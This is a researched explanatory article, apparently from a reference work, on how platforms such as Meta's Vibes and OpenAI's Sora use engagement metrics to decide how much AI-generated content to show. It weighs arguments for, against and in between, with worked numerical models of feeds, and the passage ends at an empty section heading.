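# Engagement metrics as the deciding signal for deploying more AI-generated content

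## How engagement data decides how much AI-generated content people see

Platforms, publishers and advertisers measure how people respond to AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video made mostly by a generative model. Many use these measurements to decide whether to make and show more of it. One of the better-documented cases is Vibes, a product of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

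On 25 September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in its Meta AI app, which also contains its chatbot. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), users can generate a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed, then post it to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. Meta also promised that the feed would become more personalised over time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors a first report on Vibes on 29 October. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that retention, the share of users who come back to a product after a set time, was "looking good so far", that usage was growing quickly from week to week, and that he looked forward to "ramping up the growth of Vibes over the coming months". He gave no numbers. Vibes was 34 days old, so Meta could have calculated thirty-day retention only for people who joined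 in the first few days, and such early users are seldom typical of those who come later.

Outside figures from that autumn measure downloads, a weaker signal. CNBC's *Meta's AI app has seen growth soar since launch of Vibes* (2025) cited an estimate by the research firm Appfigures of 3.9 million downloads of the Meta AI app by 18 October, up 56% on the month before. The app still trailed Sora, a rival from OpenAI that has since closed.

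Meta expanded Vibes, and by early February 2026 the company was testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). A month later the web version had project creation and timeline editing, and TestingCatalog's *Early look* (2026) judged that Vibes was turning from a feed into a creation studio. The Android app was still receiving updates on 28 July 2026. AppGoblin's *Vibes*, an outside estimate, gives that app 1.4 million installs and about 136,000 monthly users. The estimate excludes iPhones and people who watch Vibes in the Meta AI app, but even an audience a hundred times larger would be small beside Instagram's 2 billion daily users. Meta's executives did not name Vibes in their prepared remarks to investors on 29 July. The last public signs suggest that Vibes was still running but remained a minor product. How it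 fared in the autumn of 2026 is unclear.

### What companies measure

An engagement metric measures what users do with content, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and return visits. If 1,000 people see an AI-generated clip, and 620 of them watch it to the end and 40 share it, its completion rate is 62% and its share rate is 4%.

Retention counts the people who return, whereas those rates count reactions to an item. If 1,000 people first open Vibes on a Monday and 250 of them open it again the following Monday, seven-day retention is 25%. The figure depends heavily on the length of the gap, which companies often leave out. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li reported "over 80% retention" for a Facebook tool that lets people adjust their own feed, but she didn't give the period. Her figure also covered only people who had chosen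 to use the tool.

In a satisfaction survey, the platform might ask one viewer in ten thousand to rate, on a scale of one to five, whether the cat clip was worth their time. A viewer who watched to the end may well answer "one". Economists would call the answer a stated preference, meaning what people say they want or value, and the watch time evidence of a revealed preference, meaning what an observer infers people want from what they do.

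A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will respond to and orders a feed accordingly. A simple version predicts several responses and adds them up with weights:

score = (a × predicted seconds watched) + (b × predicted chance of a share)

Suppose the system predicts that a user will watch the cat clip for 12 seconds with a 1% chance of sharing it, and will look at a friend's holiday photo for 4 seconds with a 3% chance of sharing it. With a = 1 and b = 200, the clip scores 14 and the photo 10. With b = 500, the clip scores 17 and the photo 19, so the order flips even though the user and the items are the same. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides what the feed is for. A working feed has many more than two terms.

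An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares their behaviour. For example, half the users might get a feed with AI clips and the other half a feed without them. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the clips.

These tests can detect very small effects if the groups are large enough. Li told investors in July 2026 that a new ranking model had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points (0.15%), or 15 extra visits per 10,000. Meta did not describe the method, but such figures usually come from A/B tests. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation between users ÷ effect)² users. If the standard deviation is about as large as the average number of visits, detecting a 0.15% effect takes some seven million people per group. Instagram can reach that many in an afternoon.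 A survey would need millions of completed answers to detect a change of similar size, which is one reason even companies that run surveys tend to base product decisions on behaviour.

The other reason is money. Li opens her quarterly review of the business by naming two drivers of revenue: Meta's ability to deliver "engaging experiences" and how well it earns money from that engagement. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising on Meta's apps brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue.

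### The loop, step by step

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output shapes the data that determines its next output. For AI-generated content on a large platform it runs roughly like this:

1. A user, a business or the platform itself generates an item.
2. The recommender shows the item to a small first audience.
3. The platform logs what those people do: how long they watch, whether they share, whether they leave.
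4. If the item does better than its competitors, the recommender shows it to more people. Its maker sees the numbers and generates more like it, and so do imitators.
5. The larger audience's behaviour joins the data from which the recommender learns. Its predictions shift, and the next item at step 2 meets a slightly different system.

Vibes makes the fourth step unusually easy. A viewer who likes a clip can remix it on the spot, and according to a Meta help page, the remix can apply the original creator's editing choices to the viewer's own video. Meta also sends each post, including remixes, to the feeds of both the Meta AI app and the Vibes app.

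The second step is shrinking. By July 2026 Meta was using a large language model to label the topic, tone and other qualities of every public Reel (Instagram's short-video format) and feed post on Instagram. Li said the company's largest ranking models could now identify promising new Reels "at creation". With labels like these, a ranking model can score a clip by its similarity to clips that did well before, so even before anyone has watched a new clip, engagement with earlier ones can help decide how many people see it.

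No step in the loop requires a rule about AI. If AI-generated clips hold attention a little better than the alternatives, or equally well but arrive in greater numbers, their share of the feed can rise without anyone deciding that it should. Platforms do add other rules. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that 75% of Instagram's recommendations in the US came from original posts, up ten percentage points in a quarter, though an AI-generated video can be original in this sense. She later listed reducing low-quality content among the aims of the company's ranking work.

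### Four places where engagement can decide

Public argument about "the algorithm" tends to run together several decisions that different people make at different speeds.

The fastest of these decisions is the ranking of single items, which software does trillions of times a day by Zuckerberg's reckoning. Meta says better recommendations led to 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based network, in the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover all content, so they cannot show how much AI-generated posts contributed. 404 Media, a news site that had followed AI spam on Facebook for a year, argued in its 2024 article *Zuckerberg* that the recommendation system made such posts go viral by pushing posts from strangers into feeds to raise engagement. That is a well-informed inference. Measuring the effect directly would require comparing feeds with and without the AI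 posts, which Meta is in a position to do.

Launching or expanding a product is a slower decision, made by executives. For Vibes, that decision is fairly well documented. Meta told TechCrunch that it was testing a separate app because of "strong early traction" and would expand further depending on what it learned from users (*Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*). In July 2026 Zuckerberg described the same approach as a general policy. He said new apps were getting easier to ship, so Meta would build more of them and use its recommendation systems to find each one an audience. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*, reports that the twelfth new app of the year is an experimental guide to local events.

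Meta's decision to move into AI video, though, appears to predate the retention figure. *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming* (Hays, 2024) reports on an investor call held eleven months before Vibes existed. Zuckerberg said then that Meta would add "a whole new category of content" to its feeds. He had high confidence in the direction, although he said the company was still testing ideas and did not yet know what would work. On this evidence, engagement influenced how fast Meta then moved and which product it backed.

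Engagement can also determine who gets paid. Facebook's creator programme paid as much as $10 per 1,000 likes in 2024, according to 404 Media's reporting, cited by Hays. If an image costs two cents to generate (an assumed price), one image that gets 1,000 likes at that rate covers the $10 cost of a batch of 500. An illustrator who spends a day on each picture cannot make hundreds in the hope that one succeeds. Paying by the like therefore gives people with image generators a reason to produce AI slop, the common name for cheap, low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk, even if the platform has no preference for it.

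Finally, engagement data can affect the generator itself. It can steer the model without altering it, when a person or program looks at the results and changes the instructions, or it can train the model, when the results alter its internal parameters. Steering is sold most openly in advertising. In July 2026, Li described a new Meta tool that helps advertisers turn "real performance signals into their next creative decision", and more than 9 million small businesses were already using at least one of the company's AI tools for making ads. An advertiser can generate a set of variations, see which one sells, and ask for more of that kind. Meta's chatbot is a second example. Early tests found that personalised answers raised engagement, and Meta planned to personalise more. Neither case amounts to training a model on clicks.

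### What generative AI changes

Facebook and Instagram ran this engagement loop on human-made content for years. Zuckerberg describes a first era of social media made up of posts from friends and a second made up of posts from creators whom the user doesn't follow. He says AI-generated content is now adding "yet another huge corpus". This new content differs from the human-made content in three ways.

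Creators have always copied what worked, but they had to film each copy. With a generator, an extra clip costs almost nothing, so they can try a hundred versions and keep the best. The more versions they try, the higher the best completion rate will tend to be, even if no clip is any better than the others. Suppose a hundred clips all have a true completion rate of 30%, and each goes to a test audience of 200. Luck alone will spread the measured rates by about three percentage points either way, and the best clip will typically show around 38%. With ten thousand equally good clips, the best will show around 42%. Once that clip is shown more widely, its rate will fall back towards 30%, but by then its maker may have generated forty more on the same pattern.

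A model can also make a video for a single viewer. Steps 2 and 3 of the loop assume that later audiences will respond like the first one, but this video has no later audience. The platform can therefore only test how it generates videos, including the model, the prompt template and the rule for choosing subjects, and use engagement to decide which generator to keep. Meta envisions this kind of supply, which Zuckerberg called a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content."

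The platform can also be the producer. On Vibes, users supply the ideas, and Meta supplies the model, the app, the ranking and the measurements. If retention is good, a company in that position can make more content itself, without waiting for creators to notice an opportunity or sharing revenue with them. It also has a larger stake in the product it is measuring than a platform that only hosts other people's videos.

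### What companies leave unpublished

Companies readily cite engagement when they announce an expansion, but they rarely publish which metric they used, over what period, what threshold it had to meet, or what result would have made them stop. Meta told TechCrunch that it does not share specific numbers for Vibes, so people outside the company can't check the claim of "strong early traction" or know what retention would have counted as bad.

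The published numbers are easy to misread. Li said on the October 2025 call that people had created over 20 billion images using Meta's products, and that media generation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since Vibes launched. Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content* wrongly attributed all 20 billion images to the Vibes feed. Only the tenfold rise relates to Vibes, and it measures how much media people created, not whether anyone watched it.

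Some other considerations can override a good engagement figure. Generating an extra video is cheap next to filming one, but it uses computing power, and Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Meta was receiving offers to buy its computing capacity for well above what it had paid. An AI video feed has to compete with those offers and with every other use of the same chips. Legal risk also limits these decisions. Meta recorded $2.4 billion in charges for legal proceedings in that quarter, and warned that trials over young people's use of its apps might bring a material loss.

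Reputation can work faster than either. On 7 July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people make AI pictures from the photos on any adult's public Instagram account by typing its username. IANS's *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (2026) reports that Meta had opted those accounts in by default without notifying their owners. Privacy advocates, talent agencies and actors' unions objected, and a senior Indian official said the government would examine the feature's legality if it received a complaint. Meta had removed the feature by 10 July, according to Miller's *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta said that it had heard the feedback and that the feature "missed the mark". It cited no usage figures, and three days were too few to measure one-week retention.

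## Three views on letting engagement decide

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated soap opera, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white cat with an oddly drawn third leg. A platform executive might reasonably conclude that people want cat soap operas and the platform should supply more. A critic might reply that the count includes everyone who watched in disbelief and doesn't account for the animator who lost a commission. Someone in between might use view counts to rank tonight's feed, but want to hear from the viewers in six months before building a product around such videos.

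Few executives or researchers defend any one of these positions in full, so reconstructing each argument requires combining statements from several people, some of whom accept only part of the conclusion.

### The case for letting engagement decide

Meta's executives come closest to this position. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that its AI systems determine what users see, "informed by the choices they make". In 2025 Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, applied the same reasoning to AI-generated videos. ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* quotes him as saying that Facebook treats them the same as human-made videos when it fills a Reels feed. DeKraker, in *Why AI Has Taken Over Your Facebook Feed*, also reports him saying that if a user likes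 something that happens to be AI-generated, the algorithm will learn that over time, and that if a user has signalled that such content is "not for you", it will show less of it.

Put as an argument, the position runs:

1. What people do with content is evidence of what they want.
2. This evidence is plentiful and quick to collect, and it covers almost every user, including the many who never answer a survey.
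3. No editor, critic or regulator knows better what billions of different people want.
4. Overruling people's choices for their own good is paternalistic, and a platform should avoid it when the content is legal and within its rules.
5. So if people respond better to AI-generated content than to the alternatives, the platform should make and show more of it.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. Meta (2022) wrote that likes and interactions "generate billions of examples", while its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons produced far fewer data points. Even people who never tap anything leave a record. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the number of seconds someone viewed each post, sorted by topic, among the signals Meta uses to predict behaviour. If a million people see a clip and 2% answer a survey about it, the platform has the opinions of the 20,000 who were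 willing to answer, but it has watch times for all one million the same day.

This evidence would also help sort the "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" that Zuckerberg promised on Meta's July 2026 earnings call. He expected it to make Meta's services "a lot more useful and engaging". Susan Li linked usefulness and engagement more explicitly. Discussing the Reels ranking model that had slightly raised Instagram sessions, she said reshares and time spent had risen particularly strongly, and called both "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching".

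Her inference is reasonable up to a point. People who reshare a clip attach their name to it in front of friends, and they seldom do that for something they didn't care about. Time spent is weaker evidence, because people also linger over things they are trying to understand. It is also partly circular, since Meta builds its ranking models partly to predict how long people will view a post. A better model should therefore raise time spent whether or not people are happier to have seen the post. She was also talking about Reels as a whole, so her figures can't show how well AI-generated clips match the people who see them.

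The best economic support comes from people outside the company. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that people want more content than humans can supply. The shortage they describe is of very particular things that someone would enjoy but nobody makes, because the audience is too small to cover the cost. Suppose forty families would each value a cartoon about a deaf girl who drives an excavator at two dollars. No studio will make a cartoon for $80, but if a generator can make it for one dollar, it becomes worth making. Commissioning editors don't know about these forty families, so the families' viewing habits may be the only way to find them.

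Kommers and colleagues also give a historical reason to distrust critics. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed cheap commercial culture as a parasite on genuine culture, and his examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings. Those songs are now known as the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. A platform that followed Greenberg's judgment would have rejected work that many people still love.

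However, Kommers and colleagues conclude only that scholars should take slop seriously, and their explanation for its spread is a problem for anyone who wants engagement to decide. When content takes almost no money or effort to make or find, they write, it "does not have to be especially rewarding or high quality". A person who watches a free clip for eight seconds has shown a very small preference for it over swiping, and 186.5 million such preferences don't necessarily add up to much.

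Defenders can answer by pointing to whether people come back, which is a more demanding test. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, notes that engagement and the diversity of what people watch are both known to correlate with long-term retention, and that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare". The study models viewers' choices, but not their welfare. Netflix is also a favourable case because its customers pay and can cancel. Instagram is free to use, so returning to it is a much weaker endorsement.

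In practice Meta does not let engagement decide everything. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the company narrows the choice to about 1,000 videos, ranks the top 200 by predicted relevance, and then runs integrity checks on the results. That fits the fourth premise, which covers only content within the rules. Susan Li's remark in July 2026 is harder to fit. She said that more detailed data lets Meta's models learn "which engagements are more or less valuable to users". If some engagement is worth less than other engagement, Meta needs a standard for judging its value, and raw engagement can't supply one. Defenders could say that the standard is later behaviour, such as whether people return, but then their whole case would rest on retention.

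### The case against letting engagement decide

The critics include computer scientists, communication researchers and a political scientist, and few of them started from AI-generated video. Their combined argument is:

1. Engagement mostly records quick reactions, which can differ from what people want on reflection.
2. It often counts hostility as interest.
3. Generators can produce endless variations, so suppliers can fit content to the metric without making it any more valuable.
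4. Much of the harm falls on people whose behaviour the platform doesn't measure, or measures only when they happen to be watching.
5. So engagement can rise while people as a whole become worse off, and it should not settle how much AI-generated content they see.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives the fullest account of the first premise. She starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic responses and slow, deliberate judgement. Fast responses are more frequent and more similar across people, which makes them easier to predict. A recommender trained to predict behaviour will therefore become best at predicting reactions such as anger, envy and fear, and will favour the posts that provoke them. Those reactions then become new training data. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, meaning that the system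 does what its designers built it to do, but what it optimises no longer matches what people want, need or value.

Lerman writes about social media recommenders in general, so applying her argument to AI-generated clips takes an extra step. She also acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, one of the main harms she discusses. A fast reaction can also be a good guide. Someone who laughs at a cat falling off a piano hasn't deliberated, but would probably still find it funny an hour later. Lerman's argument holds only if reaction and reflection differ greatly for the content in question, which researchers have to measure.

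On the second premise, Li and Banks point out that people argue about AI slop, mock it and forward it in disgust, and that all of this can count as engagement. They also object to the division of labour that Chawla described. If the algorithm treats likes and shares as signs of interest, users have to police their own behaviour, and the "Not interested" button doesn't help them much. It adjusts the system's estimate of their tastes but doesn't let them exclude AI slop as a category, so they have to reject it one post at a time.

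Li and Banks studied users' attitudes through 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. They searched for the phrase "AI slop", which tends to find people who already dislike AI-generated content. The sample can therefore show what annoyed users object to, but not how many users are annoyed. Even in this sample, some people said they found the content entertaining.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that using retention as the measure of engagement would not fix the metric. By its account, recommender platforms made partial progress when they saw that clicks and likes were poor guides to users' longer-term interests and moved to "long-term value", but they then mostly measured that value by retention or sustained use. These are still measures of what the platform gets. Generative AI, it says, can be useful today while slowly weakening a person's thinking or relationships,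 and that person may well keep coming back. It concludes that targets "must not be reduced to engagement or continued use alone", which leaves room for engagement as one input among several.

The third premise is the most specific to AI, and a small model makes it clearer. Suppose a clip's engagement is the sum of its value to the viewer and its hook, meaning whatever holds attention without being worth anything, and that the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If a platform picks the top 1% of clips by engagement, their average value will be about 1.9 units above that of an ordinary clip. If suppliers then get a generator that lets them try far more hooks, so that the spread of hooks triples while the spread of value stays the same, the average value of the top 1% will be only about 0.8 units above that of an ordinary clip.

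In this model, engagement becomes a worse guide, but picking by engagement still beats picking at random. The critics' stronger conclusion, that engagement can rise while viewers lose out, holds only if hooks also do harm or displace value. A video that withholds its ending until the twelfth part is a plausible example. Suppliers have a motive to look for such hooks. Li and Banks note that people who despise slop in their own feeds may still find it appealing to produce when a platform pays for virality.

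Harm to other people is a separate problem, because it would remain even if engagement tracked the viewer's own interests perfectly. Li and Banks mention AI videos of the late Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. that distressed their families. A viewer who shares such a clip raises its score, and the family's distress does not lower it. *Why AI slop matters, but not like that*, a 2026 reply by Nishal, Sax and Kieslich to Kommers and colleagues, makes a similar objection. As Li and Banks summarise it, the defence of slop risks overlooking hidden social harms, lost privacy and damage to creative communities.

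*OpenAI says it's worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes the political scientist Jose Marichal, who doesn't blame people for watching fake footage of natural disasters, since anyone would want to know whether something extraordinary was happening. He sees a danger when such videos dominate what people see, because citizens need information they can mostly trust in order to govern themselves. Many people watching out of harmless curiosity can together make the supply of news worse for everyone.

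A similar problem arises in software development, where no recommender is involved. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI slop, says that individuals and organisations benefit from AI-generated content but that its cumulative effect degrades the resources developers share. For example, a contributor might generate a code change in two minutes and send it to a volunteer, who needs an hour to find out that it's useless. If the contributor is happy with the coding tool and keeps using it, the tool's retention figures will reflect that but not the hour the volunteer lost.

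These critics reject the inference that platforms should make more of something because people engaged with it. They seldom want platforms to stop collecting behavioural data. Lerman recommends combining it with surveys of people's considered preferences and direct measures of wellbeing.

### Letting engagement inform the decision, within limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out a version of the middle position when the company launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025. He said in *Sora 2* that it was easy to imagine AI video ending in an "RL-optimized slop feed". Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If the reward were watch time, the generator would learn to make videos that hold attention. It would be considerably more powerful than a recommender, which can only choose among existing videos.

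Altman's principles for Sora never mention engagement metrics. But the app did use them: according to O'Brien, both Sora and Vibes were designed to recommend videos on the basis of what people had already engaged with. Combining the principles with that design gives roughly this argument:

1. People's behaviour helps a service learn what they like.
2. What people do in the moment can differ from what they would endorse looking back.
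3. Users should therefore be able to tell the service directly what they want to see.
4. If most users don't feel better off in the long run, the company should change the product, and close it if the changes fail.
5. So engagement may guide decisions inside these limits, but it may not set the limits.

Altman made the fourth premise unusually concrete. He said that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their life is better than it would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make "significant changes", and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service. OpenAI also promised to poll users periodically on their wellbeing and to favour posts from friends over posts from strangers.

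A minimum requirement like Altman's test differs from adding a satisfaction score to the ranking formula. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) says that short-term gains alone cannot ensure lasting value for users, and that industrial systems have to balance several objectives, including profit. Companies usually do this by weighting the objectives. Suppose a company compares two feeds by adding engagement to twice the satisfaction score. A feed with engagement of 10 and satisfaction of 6 gets 22 points, and one with engagement of 20 and satisfaction of 2 gets 24. The second wins because, under this formula, enough engagement can make up for any amount of dissatisfaction. If the company instead requires satisfaction of at least 4, the second feed is rejected however engaging it is.

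This is a rather low floor, though, because the product would pass if 51% of users felt slightly better off and 49% felt much worse. The result also depends on whom OpenAI counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 people join, 600 dislike the app and leave, and 300 of the remaining 400 say that it has improved their lives. The app scores 75% among those who stayed and 30% among all who joined. Altman didn't say which group he meant, how OpenAI would word the question, or whether it would publish the answers. Users also can't observe the life they would have had without Sora, so each answer is partly a guess.

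In the same text, Altman also tried not to be paternalistic. He wanted Sora to help users reach their long-term goals, such as getting fit or starting a business. But if someone did "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too. He wanted people to use the app if they thought it was time well spent, and did not want to define that for them.

The two commitments are easier to reconcile than they look, because both make the user the judge. Altman would let people choose an angry feed tonight and say in six months that it was a mistake. Unlike a pure defender of engagement, he treats the later judgement as authoritative for the product as a whole. He leaves open what the feed should show a person who repeatedly chooses angry content and later regrets it.

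Meta has moved partly in the same direction. By July 2026, Instagram users could write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language, much as Altman had proposed for Sora. But when Susan Li reported on Facebook's similar tool, she measured its success by retention, which shows that a company can ask people what they want and still use engagement to judge the results.

People who favour limits can also consistently let engagement settle the order of clips while demanding better evidence for how much generated video to supply. If a company uses engagement to choose between two cat clips and picks the worse one, a viewer loses a few seconds, but wrongly filling half of everyone's feed with generated video is a larger mistake and slower to undo. Altman's test addresses the product as a whole, but it has little to offer Marichal's citizens or the families of dead celebrities because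 OpenAI would be polling Sora's users. The middle position needs other rules for them, and Altman did promise safeguards against misuse of people's likenesses.

### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is moral. No experiment can establish how far a company should respect a choice that people later regret, or how to weigh an artist's income against a viewer's amusement. But the three views also rest on different expectations about how feeds, suppliers and models behave, and researchers can test those.

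Almost everyone accepts that engagement tracks value to some extent. The useful question is how closely it tracks the value of additional AI-generated content. People may well value the ten most engaging clips of the day but get nothing from the extra clip that a platform adds to lengthen a session.

*Do loops magnify small differences?* An imperfect metric does more damage if a small advantage in engagement compounds into a large advantage in exposure. Suppose AI-generated clips make up 10% of a feed, and each round of ranking and imitation multiplies their ratio to other clips by 1.02. After 100 rounds, they will make up about 45%. Growth in real feeds may not compound like this, because people tire of things and platforms add rules that favour variety.

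*Can suppliers game the metric?* Gaming is hardly a problem if the easiest way to raise watch time is to make a better video. But if it is easier to hold back the ending or hire bots, engagement data become less reliable as soon as money depends on them. Critics expect AI generators to make such tricks the easier option. Defenders can reply that platforms also have better tools for catching them.

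The critics and the people who favour limits have most to settle about who is harmed. If the harm falls mainly on viewers, a good survey of them can detect it, and a test like Altman's might be enough. But a company could survey its users for years without detecting harm that falls mainly on creators, on people whom the videos impersonate or on the public's supply of news.

*Does training data suffer?* Developers collect much of a model's training data from the web, where widely shared items are likely to appear many times. Users who choose what spreads might improve the data for future models by filtering out failed pictures and keeping good ones, or they might fill it with images like shrimp-shaped Jesuses. We can't tell which from today's engagement figures, because the effects appear in later models that other companies may have trained.

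Defenders of engagement expect mistakes to correct themselves, because people get bored and leave, engagement falls, and the platform changes course. Critics doubt that engagement will fall in time, or that human creators who have given up will return when it does. Altman's approach depends on a company being willing to act on poor survey results while its engagement figures are still good.

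## Does engagement show what people value?

Engagement can rise while satisfaction falls because people often do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope someone will move the bowl. The host can't tell which from the bowl alone, and guessing wrong makes the guest's evening worse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so the failures in their model come from misreading behaviour and would happen even without advertising.

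### Impulse and considered judgement

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and impulse and considered judgement share control. If an item appeals to impulse, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, judgement decides whether to stay. Judgement also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time that impulse will probably waste. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

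- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that judgement still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to watch, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, judgement has had enough but impulse carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and cost *W* each. Therefore:

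expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher *p* makes visits longer but less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness, the average visit lasts 10 items and has a net value of 10. If the platform finds content that raises *p* to 0.8, the visit lasts 14 items and has a net value of 6. At a *p* of about 0.91, it lasts 20 items and has no net value. A manager tracking engagement would see it rise with every change up to that point. Beyond it, the user decides the app isn't worth opening, and engagement drops from 20 items to zero.

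Visits to a feed with p = 0 and q = 0.95 also last 20 items, but they are worth 20, so session length can't be used to distinguish the two feeds.

Longer visits can also be worth less when impulse plays no part, because some content takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable only if it is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer with less value per item.

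Engagement can still be a useful signal. If nothing in the feed is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed available. Content is also often both better and more moreish. If *v* rises along with *p* in the first example (v = 2 + p), the user does best with visits of about 12 items, worth 14.7. Engagement keeps rising past that point, until visits last almost 30 items and are worth nothing. A platform in this position would be right to follow engagement at first and wrong later, and its session data would not show when that changed.

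Retention is a somewhat better signal of value in this model, because users decide whether to come back using their judgement. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The same person would return to a feed worth 20 and to one worth 0.1, so retention can't show which is better. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will get from a visit, which is optimistic, since people sometimes open an app for a minute and stay much longer.

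Kleinberg and colleagues, writing about feeds in general, noted that the party comparison breaks down because no host can engineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible, whereas a platform can come close to doing this with content by choosing from a vast supply. A platform that can also generate content can get even closer.

### Two formats, with invented numbers

Imagine a company tests two formats for AI-generated video. It measures how long people watch and asks them later how much of that time was worthwhile. The figures in this example are invented.

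| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per user per day | 20 | 12 |
| Share later called worthwhile | 40% | 80% |
| Worthwhile minutes | 8 | 9.6 |
| Other minutes | 12 | 2.4 |

A easily wins an A/B test judged on watch time. With a million users, A brings the company eight million extra minutes a day but gives those users 1.6 million fewer worthwhile minutes. The activity logs would record only the extra watch time.

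The company can find this out without a survey answer for every clip. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to learn what kind of content the platform has. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If the two rise together, it can keep using its behavioural data. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If A's viewers had meant to watch for ten minutes, the other ten are a rough measure of A's moreishness.

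### What Twitter users wanted to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on a real feed, though people wrote most of the posts. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

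The table shows how the posts picked by the ranking differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
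| Wish to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

On a bell curve, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations moves an average post from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and a shift of −0.18 moves it to the 43rd. Twitter's A/B tests found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer than the chronological feed did. So a ranking that held people's attention better gave them only slightly more of what they said they wanted, and in politics it gave them less.

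The result for all topics still slightly favours the engagement ranking, and anyone citing this study against engagement should mention that. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the researchers looked at each feed at a single moment.

A newer study suggests the type of engagement matters a good deal. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). The posts that X's ranking favoured from that pool had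 a weak negative correlation with those values, at −0.15.

People's own likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, 7 replies add 189 points to a score, about twice the 93 points added by 93 likes. A user who often replies to correct strangers could therefore be shown more posts that they want to correct.

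Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. A general list of values is also only a rough guide to what someone wants from a feed, since a person may care deeply about nature but open X to read about football.

### AI-written comments and titles

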